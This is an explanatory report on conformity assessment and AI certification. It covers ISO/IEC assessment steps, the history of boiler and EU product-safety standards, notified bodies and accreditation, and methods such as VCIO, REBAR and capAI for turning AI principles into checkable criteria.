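# Can AI principles be certified? Conformity assessment from value statements to frontier models

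## What conformity assessment is and what it needs from a principle

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets written requirements. A laboratory that tests toys for lead is doing it, and so is an auditor who checks how a hospital keeps its records. Its best-known product is the certificate. Since the late 2010s, governments, companies and expert groups have published principles that AI should be fair, transparent or safe, and many have promised to follow them. A regulator, or a loan applicant rejected by an AI system, might reasonably want proof that a particular system meets those principles. Certification can provide that proof only where an assessor can check the requirement.

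### Two sets of principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. Five of them concern AI itself: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD wrote them to guide governments and the people who build and run AI, and the wording leaves room for judgement. Under the safety principle, for instance, a system should pose no "unreasonable" risk, but the OECD gives no figure for how much risk is reasonable.

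The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed in 2018, went a step further in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019. It began with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these it derived seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and step in
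- technical robustness and safety, which includes accuracy and resistance to attack
- privacy and data governance, which also covers the quality of the data
- transparency about how the system works and what it can't do
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including access for disabled people
- societal and environmental well-being, such as limiting the energy a system uses
- accountability, including audits and a way to seek redress

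The group also supplied a list of questions that developers could ask themselves. It called the seven items "requirements", but an assessor with only the list would not know what counts as passing.

### The steps, followed through one air tank

The standard vocabulary comes from two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), standard 17000, defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, usually found in a law, a standard or a technical specification. It applies to an "object", which can be a product, a process, a person, an organisation or even a claim. An assessment that finds a requirement unmet is still a conformity assessment. The vocabulary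 grew out of product certification for traditional manufactured goods, which are the easiest examples to follow.

A steel tank that holds compressed air in a workshop at up to 10 bar, roughly ten times atmospheric pressure, can kill someone if it bursts. Suppose the relevant standard sets the thickness of the steel and the quality of the welds, and also requires a proof test. In the test, the tank is filled with water and held at 15 bar for half an hour, and it must not leak or permanently change shape.

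The first step is *selection*, or planning and preparation. The assessor establishes which model of tank is being assessed and which edition of the standard applies, then uses a sampling rule to pick, say, three tanks from the production line. The next step is *determination*, or gathering evidence. A technician fills the three tanks, raises the pressure and records what happens, while a colleague examines the welds and compares the drawings with the standard.

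The next steps are *review and decision*. Someone considers whether the evidence was suitable and sufficient, for example whether the gauge was accurate and the sample represented the production line, and then decides whether the tank meets the requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to designing assessment schemes, treats the decision as the defining activity of the whole process. If the decision is favourable, *attestation* follows, which means issuing a statement that the requirements are met. The statement may be a certificate, a mark on the product or an entry in a database.

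In attestation, a certificate can cover every tank of a model even though the test report covers only three. Extending the conclusion to the rest depends on the sampling rule and on some reason to think that the factory makes them all alike. Even then, as ISO/IEC point out, a statement of conformity conveys assurance but does not by itself give any legal guarantee.

The last step, *surveillance*, repeats some of the assessment so that the statement stays valid. The factory may switch steel suppliers, or a welding machine may drift out of adjustment. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, describes one arrangement in EU product law in which an outside assessor examines a specimen of the design and later tests samples from production at random intervals. If the tanks no longer pass, the body that issued the certificate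 can suspend or withdraw it.

### Who assesses, and what each activity establishes

ISO and IEC classify assessments by who carries them out. A tank maker that tests its own tanks is doing a first-party assessment. A second party has an interest as a user, like a garage chain that checks tanks before buying them. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

Under these definitions, an assessment by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant works on behalf of the manufacturer and under its control. ISO/IEC also list regulators who enforce consumer-protection law among the organisations that can represent users, so their checks are second-party, even though most people would consider a regulator independent.

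The names of the activities cause more trouble in debates about AI, where "audit", "evaluation" and "certification" often pass for synonyms.

| Activity | What it consists of | For the air tank |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining one or more characteristics by a set procedure | A laboratory raises the pressure to 15 bar and records leaks and deformation |
| Inspection | Examining the object and determining whether it conforms, by professional judgement where the requirement is general | An inspector examines the welds and fittings |
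| Audit | Gathering information and evaluating it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand | An auditor checks whether the factory follows its welding procedure |
| Certification | A third party's statement that the object meets the specified requirements | A certification body issues a certificate for the model |
| Accreditation | An authoritative body's attestation that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent for a stated task | An accreditation body confirms that the laboratory can run pressure tests properly |

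A manufacturer's own statement of conformity has a separate name, "declaration". Under ISO/IEC's draft guide, a scheme can have laboratories report test results without saying whether the item passed. An AI model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) is this kind of result. It becomes part of a conformity assessment once somebody has specified what score the model needs and why.

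ISO does not issue certificates, and its *Conformity assessment* page directs anyone who wants one to an outside certification body. Accreditation bodies oversee these certification bodies and must meet a standard of their own. CEN and CENELEC describe the arrangement as five levels, from the requirements on the object being assessed up to the requirements on the accreditors. International agreements let a certificate from one country count in another. IAF's *Resources for Conformity Assessment* page carries a notice that the International Accreditation Forum, long one of the umbrella organisations, ceased operations on 1 January 2026. The page directs readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

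### "This system is fair"

We can try the same steps on an AI principle. For example, an employer uses a system that ranks job applicants, and the vendor wants a certificate that the system is fair.

Selection is already difficult. The object could be the model that produces the scores, the software around it, or the employer's whole hiring procedure, including the manager who can overrule the ranking. The assessor also needs a sample of applicants, but cannot tell which sample is suitable without knowing what to measure. According to ISO/IEC's draft guide, assessment activities cannot begin until the object and the specified requirements are known.

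Suppose the assessor goes ahead anyway and collects data on 500 male and 500 female applicants. The system shortlisted 100 of the men (20%) and 75 of the women (15%), so it favours men by that measure. But 200 of the men and 150 of the women were qualified, and everyone on the shortlist was qualified, so the system treated the two groups equally in the sense that it picked half of the qualified applicants in each. The measurements are accurate, and more data would not settle which comparison "fair" refers to. Nobody has specified how large a gap is too large, either.

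The process therefore stalls at the decision. The reviewer can either decline to reach a conclusion or choose a measure and a limit and decide on that basis. In the second case, the certificate would attest to the assessor's own idea of fairness, and a competing assessor could review the same 1,000 applicants and refuse to issue one. Surveillance has the same problem, since nobody knows which number to watch.

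A fair objection to this is that an experienced inspector could judge a requirement such as "the system shall be fair". ISO and IEC expressly allow general requirements, and the draft guide gives "safe to use" as an example. Inspectors apply such requirements every day by professional judgement, and "the system shall be fair" is also a stated expectation if the vocabulary is read literally.

A general requirement is assessable when the people who apply it share enough background to agree on whether it is met. An engineer who judges an air tank safe relies on design codes, known properties of steel and a long record of tanks that failed, and another engineer with the same training would usually agree. But two conscientious assessors of the hiring system can have all the same facts and still disagree, because they hold different views about what applicants are owed. When assessors lack enough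 shared background, somebody has to turn the requirement into a *criterion*, a condition precise enough for an assessor to decide whether the object meets it.

Other industries seem to have done this work before certification took hold. For *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) interviewed experts in fields including aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and cybersecurity. It concluded that principles, standards and assessment techniques have to develop before certification can be effective, and that it was consistently among the last elements of governance to mature. The evidence is expert opinion rather than a measured comparison of schemes, but it fits the logic of the steps. CDEI still wanted discussion of certification to start early, alongside the work on standards.

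### Five conditions for certifying a principle

The steps imply five conditions for a principle. A principle that fails them can still guide a designer or a legislature, but readers will learn little from a certificate that cites it.

**A defined object.** "AI should be fair" applies to AI in general, which can't be tested. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the current guide to drafting standards that assessors can use, recommends that every such document specify its object, explicitly or implicitly. This is hard to do for software. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a vendor that offers an airport authority two face-identification systems. Both rest on the same open-source models and passed identical tests, but one runs faster and costs much more. The authority regards them as the same system and the vendor does not. Their dispute is about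 price, but whether the systems are the same also determines whether test evidence for one counts as evidence for the other.

**A decidable criterion.** ISO/IEC's draft guide recommends stating requirements as results or outcomes, with limiting values and tolerances where these apply, in wording that different assessors will apply consistently. An earlier draft of that guide, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), adds that the maker, a buyer and an independent body should each be able to assess the object against the same text. Loose rules for carrying out an assessment let a scheme cover many cases but allow the assessments to differ significantly. Very detailed rules bring consistency but can leave the scheme narrow or slow to improve, which is a real drawback for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

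**The test must be valid.** It has to measure the quality the principle describes, a property researchers call construct validity. A criterion can be decidable and still have little to do with the principle. For example, an assessor can quickly check whether a provider has a written fairness policy, but having one doesn't show that the provider's system is fair. The water test is valid because it loads the steel much as service does, only harder. Software has no comparably convenient test. CEN and CENELEC report that under the EU's former medical device directives, the designated outside assessors (called notified bodies) insisted on examining a software maker's full quality system, on the grounds that nobody can test software exhaustively. The current rules no longer make that route mandatory, yet CEN and CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that has chosen the routes built around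 checking the product. Assessing the process makes the job feasible but gives the assessor less direct evidence of how the product behaves.

**A competent and independent assessor.** Accreditation attests to competence only in specific activities. A body that wants accreditation for certifying fairness needs an agreed method on which its accreditor can examine it, so this condition depends on the previous two. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, which can mean freedom from conflicts of interest. Their definition of a third party requires independence from the provider and the absence of a user interest, but does not cover who pays. A laboratory that depends on the tank maker's fees for its income can therefore qualify as a third party, but its impartiality has to be established separately.

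**The result has to stay true for a known time.** Steel corrodes slowly, at rates engineers can estimate, so they can schedule inspections accordingly. An AI system can change overnight. In another of Ferrario's cases, a hospital uses a certified system to sort emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model on new hospital data in overnight updates for about a month and introduces different fairness constraints, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy holds steady, and the provider maintains that it is still the same system, but many of the clinicians want a full reassessment. ISO/IEC's draft guide suggests that a scheme's rules set out in advance how far an object can change before it has to be reassessed. A new grade of steel might require reassessing the tank. For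 a model under continual retraining, somebody would have to decide which nightly update ends the certificate.

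## How product safety law turned broad goals into checkable standards

The workshop air tank can meet all five conditions because engineers and insurers spent much of the nineteenth century working out why steam boilers kept exploding. In the 1830s some engineers believed that an overheated boiler turned its water into explosive hydrogen. Experiments funded by the US government at the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, found no support for the idea.

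### Boilers and fire doors

In 1854 factory owners and engineers in Manchester founded an association to inspect its members' boilers regularly. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling inspection and insurance together in Connecticut in 1866. Boiler owners in Mannheim set up an inspection association the same year, after an explosion at a local brewery. That association was a forerunner of Germany's TÜV companies, which now certify all kinds of products.

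The inspectors had something definite to measure. A gauge showed the pressure, and simple mechanics related it to the stress in the metal. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress that tends to split the wall lengthwise equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall's thickness. For a tank at 10 bar (1 megapascal) with a radius of 250 mm and a 5 mm wall, the stress is 50 megapascals, well below the level of about 235 megapascals at which a common grade of steel begins to stretch permanently.

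William Fairbairn, an engineer who helped found the Manchester association, measured how much weaker a boiler's riveted seams were than its solid plate. A joint with one row of rivets kept about 56% of the plate's strength, and a joint with two rows kept about 70%. Two inspectors who disagreed about a boiler could use these figures to redo the calculation.

Electrical equipment followed a generation later. Insurers sent an engineer, William Merrill, to examine the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, and the next year he opened a testing laboratory there with their money. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose first standard, in 1903, covered tin-clad fire doors. A laboratory can mount such a door in the wall of a furnace and time how long it holds back the fire. The insurers had good reason to want accurate results because they paid when a warehouse burned down.

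Even with good measurements, states had no common rules for boilers. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people, and Ohio adopted rules in 1911. Manufacturers risked having to build a different boiler for every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers responded with a single code, dated 1914, that any state could adopt.

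### From tractor seats to essential requirements

Western Europe had the same problem on a larger scale. The European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, tried to replace conflicting national rules with directives that put the technical detail into law. Ministers had to adopt each directive unanimously, so one government could delay it over a measurement that mattered to its manufacturers. In 1978 they adopted a directive devoted to the driver's seat on wheeled tractors. They agreed on a framework for pressure vessels in 1976 but didn't adopt the first detailed directives under it until 1984, and those covered only gas cylinders.

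The Court of Justice eased the problem in 1979 with its *Cassis de Dijon* judgment, which concerned a French liqueur too weak for German rules on spirits. The Court held that a member state must, in principle, admit a product that is lawfully on sale in another. But governments could still block imports on genuine safety grounds, so dangerous products needed common rules anyway.

In May 1985 ministers adopted a resolution on a "new approach" under which legislation would state only the *essential requirements*, meaning the results a product must achieve to be safe, and European standards bodies would supply the technical detail. Manufacturers could choose whether to follow the standards, but if they did, national authorities would have to presume that the product met the essential requirements. The Community had used a similar arrangement for low-voltage electrical equipment since 1973. From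 1987 a treaty change let ministers adopt most such laws by qualified majority, so a single country could no longer veto them.

The first New Approach directive, in 1987, covered simple pressure vessels, which include the air tank. The current version, from 2014, requires manufacturers to prepare the parts without causing cracks or surface defects that would make the vessel unsafe. A European standard, EN 286-1, sets out the details for materials, welding and testing.

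Some of the directive's requirements are precise. For example, it caps the calculated stress in the wall at 60% of the steel's yield strength or 30% of its tensile strength, whichever is lower. Legislators could put a number in the law when one had already been agreed. Even the general requirements concerned a particular kind of object and a known way for it to fail, so the standards bodies started from something much narrower than "AI should be fair".

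### From a request to a CE marking

The process starts when the European Commission issues a *standardisation request* for standards that support a law. The request goes to one or more of the three European standards bodies, which are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI (the telecommunications specialist). At CEN, a technical committee drafts the text, and experts join through their national standards bodies. Many work for manufacturers, laboratories or inspection companies. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part, but the range of participants is limited, according to a Commission evaluation summarised for the European Parliament in *European product act* (Ashton, 2026). After public comment, the national bodies vote, and the approved text becomes a *harmonised standard*.

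The Commission checks the standard against its request and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which triggers the *presumption of conformity*. If the air tank complies with EN 286-1, authorities must treat it as meeting the essential requirements that the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. An annex to each harmonised standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements, and the presumption covers only those requirements. A government that thinks a cited standard falls short of them can formally object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

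A manufacturer may ignore the standard and show in some other way that its tank is safe, but it then has to build the argument itself and persuade an assessor who has no agreed text to check it against. So a voluntary standard can be hard to avoid in practice. The presumption also changes the assessor's job. An engineer who examines the tank no longer has to decide how much weld damage is compatible with "safe", because the committee has already decided and the Commission has accepted its decision.

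The relevant product law sets out which assessment procedures, or *modules*, the manufacturer may use. Some modules require a notified body, which the manufacturer can choose from any member state, provided the body's designation covers the product. After the assessment, the manufacturer signs an EU *declaration of conformity*, which makes it legally responsible for the claim, and puts the *CE marking* on the tank. No authority approves the product before sale, although the marking looks like an official approval. Many products carry it without any outside examination.

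National authorities check products after they go on sale, through *market surveillance*. They can test products and order a manufacturer to correct or recall them, but they don't check many. Ashton reports that they checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024. Customs checks fell from 203 per million imports in 2022 to 82 per million in 2024 as the number of parcels grew. In spring 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices sold through four large online marketplaces. They found that 55% broke the rules, and judged 84% dangerous after laboratory tests.

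Consumer organisations had similar results with products bought from the online marketplaces Temu and SHEIN. Of the 81 products they tested, 59 failed European safety standards, according to *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny* (Soares, 2026). Neither exercise sampled the market at random, and the authorities had chosen categories where they expected problems, so the figures don't measure the failure rate of CE-marked goods in general. They do suggest that a manufacturer's declaration is unreliable when the manufacturer has no reason to fear a check.

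### Eight modules and one tank

In 2008 the EU reorganised the New Approach into the New Legislative Framework. Decision 768/2008, one of the framework's two main acts, is a template containing definitions, duties and eight assessment modules. Legislators copy these into individual product laws, adjusting them where necessary.

| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| A: internal production control | The manufacturer documents the design, controls production and declares conformity. Variants add supervised tests or random checks. |
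| B: type examination | A notified body examines the design, usually with a specimen. Because B doesn't cover production, a manufacturer has to combine it with C, D, E or F. |
| C: conformity to type | The manufacturer makes sure that production matches the approved type. C1 adds supervised tests on every product, and C2 adds checks at random intervals. |
| D: production quality assurance | A notified body approves and audits the quality system for production and final testing. |
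| E: product quality assurance | A notified body approves and audits the quality system for final inspection and testing only. |
| F: product verification | A notified body checks every product, or a statistical sample, against the approved type. |
| G: unit verification | A notified body examines the design and construction of a one-off product. |
| H: full quality assurance | A notified body approves and audits the quality system for design, production and testing. H1 adds an examination of the design. |

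The modules differ in how much an outsider does and in what the outsider looks at. Under F and G a notified body examines actual products, while under D, E and H it mainly examines the organisation that makes them. A factory with a million identical valves might prefer D to having an inspector handle each one, and a company building a single large industrial boiler might prefer G. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain that the variants exist to give riskier products enough protection without imposing a heavier module than necessary. (They also note that the AI Act's own procedure with a notified body largely mirrors H1.)

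The rules for simple pressure vessels show how risk decides the module. The law multiplies the tank's maximum working pressure in bar by its volume in litres. The result is a rough guide to the energy the tank would release if it burst. For four steel tanks, all working at 10 bar, the rules come out like this:

| Volume | Pressure × volume | Before production | Before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 litres | 40 | Sound engineering practice, no CE marking | No module |
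| 15 litres | 150 | Module B | C or C1 |
| 100 litres | 1,000 | Module B | C1 or C2 |
| 500 litres | 5,000 | Module B | C1 |

The thresholds are 50, 200 and 3,000. A maker of 15-litre tanks can control its own production once a notified body has accepted the design. A notified body has every 500-litre tank pressurised to one and a half times its design pressure, which for a 10-bar design gives the 15-bar test described earlier. Following the harmonised standard saves work here too, because the manufacturer can then ask for the design to be examined on paper instead of having to submit a prototype.

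Negotiators could have picked 2,500 instead of 3,000 as the threshold, since physics doesn't dictate either number, but everyone accepted the scale they were using. Anyone who can read the pressure and volume on the tank's nameplate can work out which modules apply.

### Who checks the assessors

Many notified bodies are private companies, and manufacturers choose and pay them. Decision 768/2008 bars a notified body from designing, making or selling the products it assesses, and from tying its assessors' pay to the number or results of their assessments. Such rules don't guarantee a good assessment. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with unapproved silicone while holding a valid certificate from a notified body.

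The other main act from 2008, Regulation 765/2008, covers the competence of assessors. Each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's, describe as a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors the private assessors. The accreditation body assesses testing laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, inspection bodies against ISO/IEC 17020 and bodies that certify products against ISO/IEC 17065. At a laboratory that tests air tanks, it would check the gauges' calibration and the technicians' training, and might watch a test.

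If accreditors competed for business, an assessor could apply to the most lenient one. The regulation therefore bars national accreditation bodies from competing with one another or with the assessors they oversee, and normally requires an assessor to apply in its own country.

Accreditors evaluate each other against ISO/IEC 17011 through an association called European co-operation for Accreditation. Experts from other countries' accreditation bodies visit and observe the work. An accreditor that passes is itself presumed to conform to the legal requirements for accreditors, and authorities across the EU must accept its certificates. Evaluators could be too lenient, since their peers will later evaluate them. But a lax accreditor in one country lets unsafe products into all the others, so its peers have some reason to be strict.

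Accreditation is the usual route to becoming a notified body, but the 2008 rules do not require it. A government can use other evidence to show that an assessor is competent, in which case the Commission and other member states get two months to object instead of two weeks.

### Private standards become part of EU law

Under the New Approach, private organisations wrote the detailed standards and public authorities gave them legal effect. The legal status of these harmonised standards remained unclear for decades, until the Court of Justice partly settled it in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016).

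James Elliott built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The builder paid for the repairs and sued its supplier. The dispute depended partly on a European standard for such stone, so the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice had the power to interpret that standard.

The Court held that it did. CEN had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it and supervised the process, and citation in the Official Journal gave it legal effects. A cited harmonised standard is therefore part of EU law. The Court also held that the presumption of conformity, which helps a product enter the market, did not oblige the Irish court to find the stone good enough under Irish sales law. A buyer can therefore still win a case over a product that enjoys the presumption.

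Even if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the Official Journal lists only their titles and numbers, and national standards bodies sell the texts. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because citizens need to know what the law requires and be able to check whether others comply. It did not decide whether the standards can be protected by copyright.

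The judgments made the system more accountable but also strained it. According to Ashton, the Court's recognition of harmonised standards as law slowed an already slow process. Free access threatens the sales that help fund the standards bodies and complicates the use of international standards, which are copyrighted. BusinessEurope, an employers' organisation, wants the revised law to provide compensation if standards become free.

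When standards arrive late or not at all, the Commission can write its own *common specifications*, which give manufacturers another way to show that they comply. Industry groups dislike this because they want industry to keep leading the process. In June 2026 EU negotiators agreed to extend the power to more product laws but to limit it to 48 months. The Commission may skip the request to the standards bodies only as a last resort, and must report what else it tried.

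### A revision that has yet to appear

The Commission planned to deal with these problems in 2026 by revising the rules on standardisation, the New Legislative Framework and market surveillance together, under the name European Product Act. CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* describes their request in January for a package of two laws. By May, two laws were expected, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026), with one covering the framework and market surveillance and the other revising the standardisation rules.

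According to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, the Commission finished its impact assessment at the end of May and intended to publish by the end of September. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft that would make online marketplaces liable, charge a fee for market surveillance and centralise enforcement. Publication then slipped to October and beyond. Soares called the act "upcoming" on 25 November 2026, so the 2008 framework remains in place. Even after adoption, new modules would apply only once legislators had written them into the individual product laws, as Jacobs and colleagues point out.

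### What the system took for granted

The framework developed around physical hazards, which engineers could usually describe in shared units. Governments helped build the record of failures that engineers relied on. From 1882, British law required owners to report boiler explosions, and the Board of Trade investigated them and published its findings. A committee writing a boiler standard could look up which parts had failed, at what pressure, and after how many years of corrosion.

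Members of such a committee may argue about wall thickness, and some will have commercial reasons for preferring a thinner wall, but they all agree that the tank must not burst. The dispute over the hiring system is about the goal itself, and even groups with very different interests seem to doubt that standards committees should settle disputes of that kind. BusinessEurope has proposed a check within the Commission that would, among other things, keep political questions away from standards committees. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, would replace the present system with a permanent, independent body inside the Commission, where lawyers and technical experts could assess standards against fundamental rights.

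The framework also focuses on when a product first goes on the market. That works for a tank that leaves the factory in its final form. A 2022 Commission evaluation found that it works less well for products that people repair or recycle, which may need to be assessed again.

Standards can also be checkable when the harm isn't physical. The EU uses a harmonised standard for the accessibility of public-sector websites and apps, where the harm is that a disabled person can't use a public service. One of its criteria is a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background, which software can measure in seconds. The European standards bodies could adopt that number because web developers, researchers and disability organisations had been working since the 1990s on what makes a page unreadable.

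## Methods for breaking a principle down into criteria

When governments and expert groups began publishing AI principles, "transparency" and "accountability" had no measurable criterion comparable to the contrast ratio for websites. From about 2020, several groups designed methods for turning such principles into criteria an assessor can check. Some start with a value and break it down into more specific requirements. Others follow the stages of a development project or start with the risks of a particular system.

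### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

One of the earliest methods is the VCIO model, named after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. It appeared in the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), a report by philosophers, engineers and social scientists, most of them in Germany. VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, led the group.

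A *value* is a general ethical concern, such as transparency. A *criterion* defines what would fulfil or violate the value. Assessors usually can't observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they rely on *indicators*, which are signs that it does. For each indicator, the assessor records an *observable*, normally one of several graded answers. "Criterion" has a looser meaning here than elsewhere in conformity assessment, because a VCIO criterion can be quite general and only the observables are precise enough for an assessor to decide.

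The group illustrated the model with a lake. Everyone agrees that the lake should be managed sustainably and its water should be of good quality. But the people who drink the water disagree with the people who fish there about phosphate, because the drinkers want less of it than is best for the fish. A laboratory can measure the phosphate precisely, but the measurement does not settle which level to aim for.

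For this reason the group insisted that no level follows logically from the one above it. Someone has to make a value judgement at every step and defend it to the people affected. Parties using VCIO can therefore still disagree about a principle, but they have a specific indicator or threshold to disagree about.

The model covers both the system and the way people develop and use it. The group worried that a method based purely on process would invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. But a purely technical method would not check whether anyone explains the system's decisions to the people they affect.

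The group also proposed a label like a refrigerator's energy efficiency label, with a grade from A to G for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the group arrived at these six by analysing more than 100 sets of AI ethics guidelines.

The grades describe the system regardless of how it is used. Software that predicts whether a convict will reoffend would get the same grades whether a parole board used it or a social worker used it to plan the convict's return to society. A separate matrix classifies the use by how severe the harm could be and how much the affected person depends on the decision. Its classes run from 0, where ethical requirements are unnecessary, to 4, where nobody should use an algorithmic system. A regulator could then require, for example, a B for transparency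 in class 3.

### Transparency in a loan-decision system

The group's tables of indicators were only illustrations. Two years later, VDE published Hauschke and Hildebrandt's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (2022), a specification that an assessor could apply. They worked out the indicators with experts from universities and companies such as Bosch, SAP and Siemens. They kept five values and moved environmental sustainability under fairness. Transparency has four criteria and twelve indicators.

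Consider a bank that uses an AI system to accept or reject loan applications. One path down the four levels looks like this:

| Level | In the loan system |
|---|---|
| Value | Transparency |
| Criterion | Intelligibility |
| Indicator | Do the explanations adequately inform the people affected, in this case the applicants? |
| Observable | Five possible grades: A (the bank based its explanations on applicants' feedback), B, C, D or G (it did not adapt them to applicants at all) |

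Suppose a bank gives a rejected applicant a printout of 40 variable names and their weights. The bank's analysts find this useful, but few applicants could understand it. The bank has no other version, so the assessor records a G.

The bank does well on the other three indicators of intelligibility. In the specification, A is worth 0 points, B is worth 1, and so on up to 6 for G, so a lower score is better.

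| Indicator | What the assessor finds | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | The bank compared several models and used the most intelligible one that could do the job | A | 0 |
| Explainability | An interface shows the reasons for each decision, but not the system's whole logic | B | 1 |
| Information for users | The bank designed the interface with feedback from its loan officers | B | 1 |
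| Information for applicants | The bank has only the technical printout | G | 6 |

The scores add up to 8, and dividing by four gives 2, which is a C for intelligibility. Suppose the bank's grades on the other three criteria are A for documentation of the data, A for documentation of the system and B for outsiders' access to the system. The average for transparency is then (0 + 0 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 0.75, which rounds to 1, so the bank gets a B.

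If a regulator requires at least a C, the bank passes by one grade, even though rejected applicants can't understand why the system turned them down. Under the simplest minimum rule, the value gets the grade of its worst indicator, which is a G, so the bank fails.

The calculation in effect gives the indicators unequal weights, although it looks like a plain average. Intelligibility makes up a quarter of the transparency score, and the information for applicants makes up a quarter of the intelligibility score, so its weight is one sixteenth. The criterion for documenting the data has only two indicators, so each has a weight of one eighth. A record of where the data came from therefore counts twice as much as an explanation that applicants can follow. This difference can arise without anyone intending it, because it depends only on how many indicators each criterion has.

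An indicator with weight *w* adds 6*w* to the weighted average when it scores a G. If the pass mark is a C, or 2 points, the overall score can still pass with a G on any one indicator whose weight is one third or less, as long as all the others are perfect.

### Averages and minimum rules

The AI Ethics Impact Group recommended minimum requirements because it regarded its indicators as necessary conditions that can't compensate for one another. A low salt level in drinking water doesn't make up for too much phosphate, whereas a pupil can offset a D in one mathematics test with a B in the next. For example, if a developer checks a system for bias and then does nothing about the bias it finds, the people affected are no better off than if it had never checked.

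Hauschke and Hildebrandt chose averages instead, with a partial safeguard. They allow for "negative anchor" indicators, where a G lowers the whole criterion to a G but does not override grades beyond that criterion. None of the twelve transparency indicators is a negative anchor. Even if the information for applicants were one, the bank would still pass. Intelligibility would score 6, but the average for transparency would be (0 + 0 + 6 + 1) / 4 = 1.75, which rounds to 2, a C.

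Averaging does have advantages. The group acknowledged that a minimum rule gives a company little reason to improve anything except its weakest item, and suggested adding a "+" to the grade when several indicators exceed the minimum. The worst of twelve grades also depends on a single judgement, so one mistake by an assessor can change the label. A sensible compromise would be to set minimums for the few indicators essential to a value and average the rest, though someone would have to choose those few, and loan applicants would probably choose differently from the bank.

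*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a recent descendant of VCIO, uses a minimum in a different way, and the results can mislead. The paper presents a test for autonomous machines, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It starts with five principles for military AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For a drone that searches for targets, it breaks these down into 43 key attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables.

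REBAR's observables come from the logs of a simulator instead of an assessor's answers to a questionnaire. One might be whether the drone detects a vehicle in at least half of the video frames that show it. Each observable has an "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100, which depends on conditions such as fog, rain and altitude. The easiest condition determines the difficulty of the trial, so a drone that succeeds in thick fog and broad daylight gets credit only for the daylight. The people running the test can adjust these scales, so much of the judgement now goes into designing them.

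In Diller and colleagues' worked example, a drone attempts three tasks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. On the first run it succeeds at all three, so its score is the lowest difficulty, 30, and its "confidence", the share of tasks it achieved, is 100%. On the second run it fails the easiest task. The method leaves out failures before taking the minimum, so the score rises to 50 while the confidence falls to 67%. A buyer who saw only the score would take the failure for an improvement. Over both runs the drone scores 40 with 83% confidence. Diller and colleagues wanted to track successes and failures separately, and the two numbers together do that.

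They tried the method on a simulated drone looking for assets such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations. The drone was good at telling bystanders from adversaries and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilians, even in easy conditions, and the team concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. Averaging the five attributes they examined could have hidden this problem, because the drone did well on the other four.

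Breaking down the principles takes a lot of work by people who understand both robotics and the field where the robots will be used. A simulation also can't show whether a physical kill switch works.

### Methods that follow the development process

Researchers at Oxford and Bologna designed *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) as a procedure for the EU's AI Act, which was then a proposal. The procedure organises its questions around five stages of a system's life: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. At each stage, an organisation reviews how well it can prevent failures, respond to them and correct them.

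The procedure produces three documents. The *internal review protocol* is a detailed record that stays confidential, like accounting data, though the company may have to disclose it in a contract or a lawsuit. The *summary datasheet* contains the information for the EU's public database of high-risk systems. The *external scorecard* is an optional public document that summarises the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

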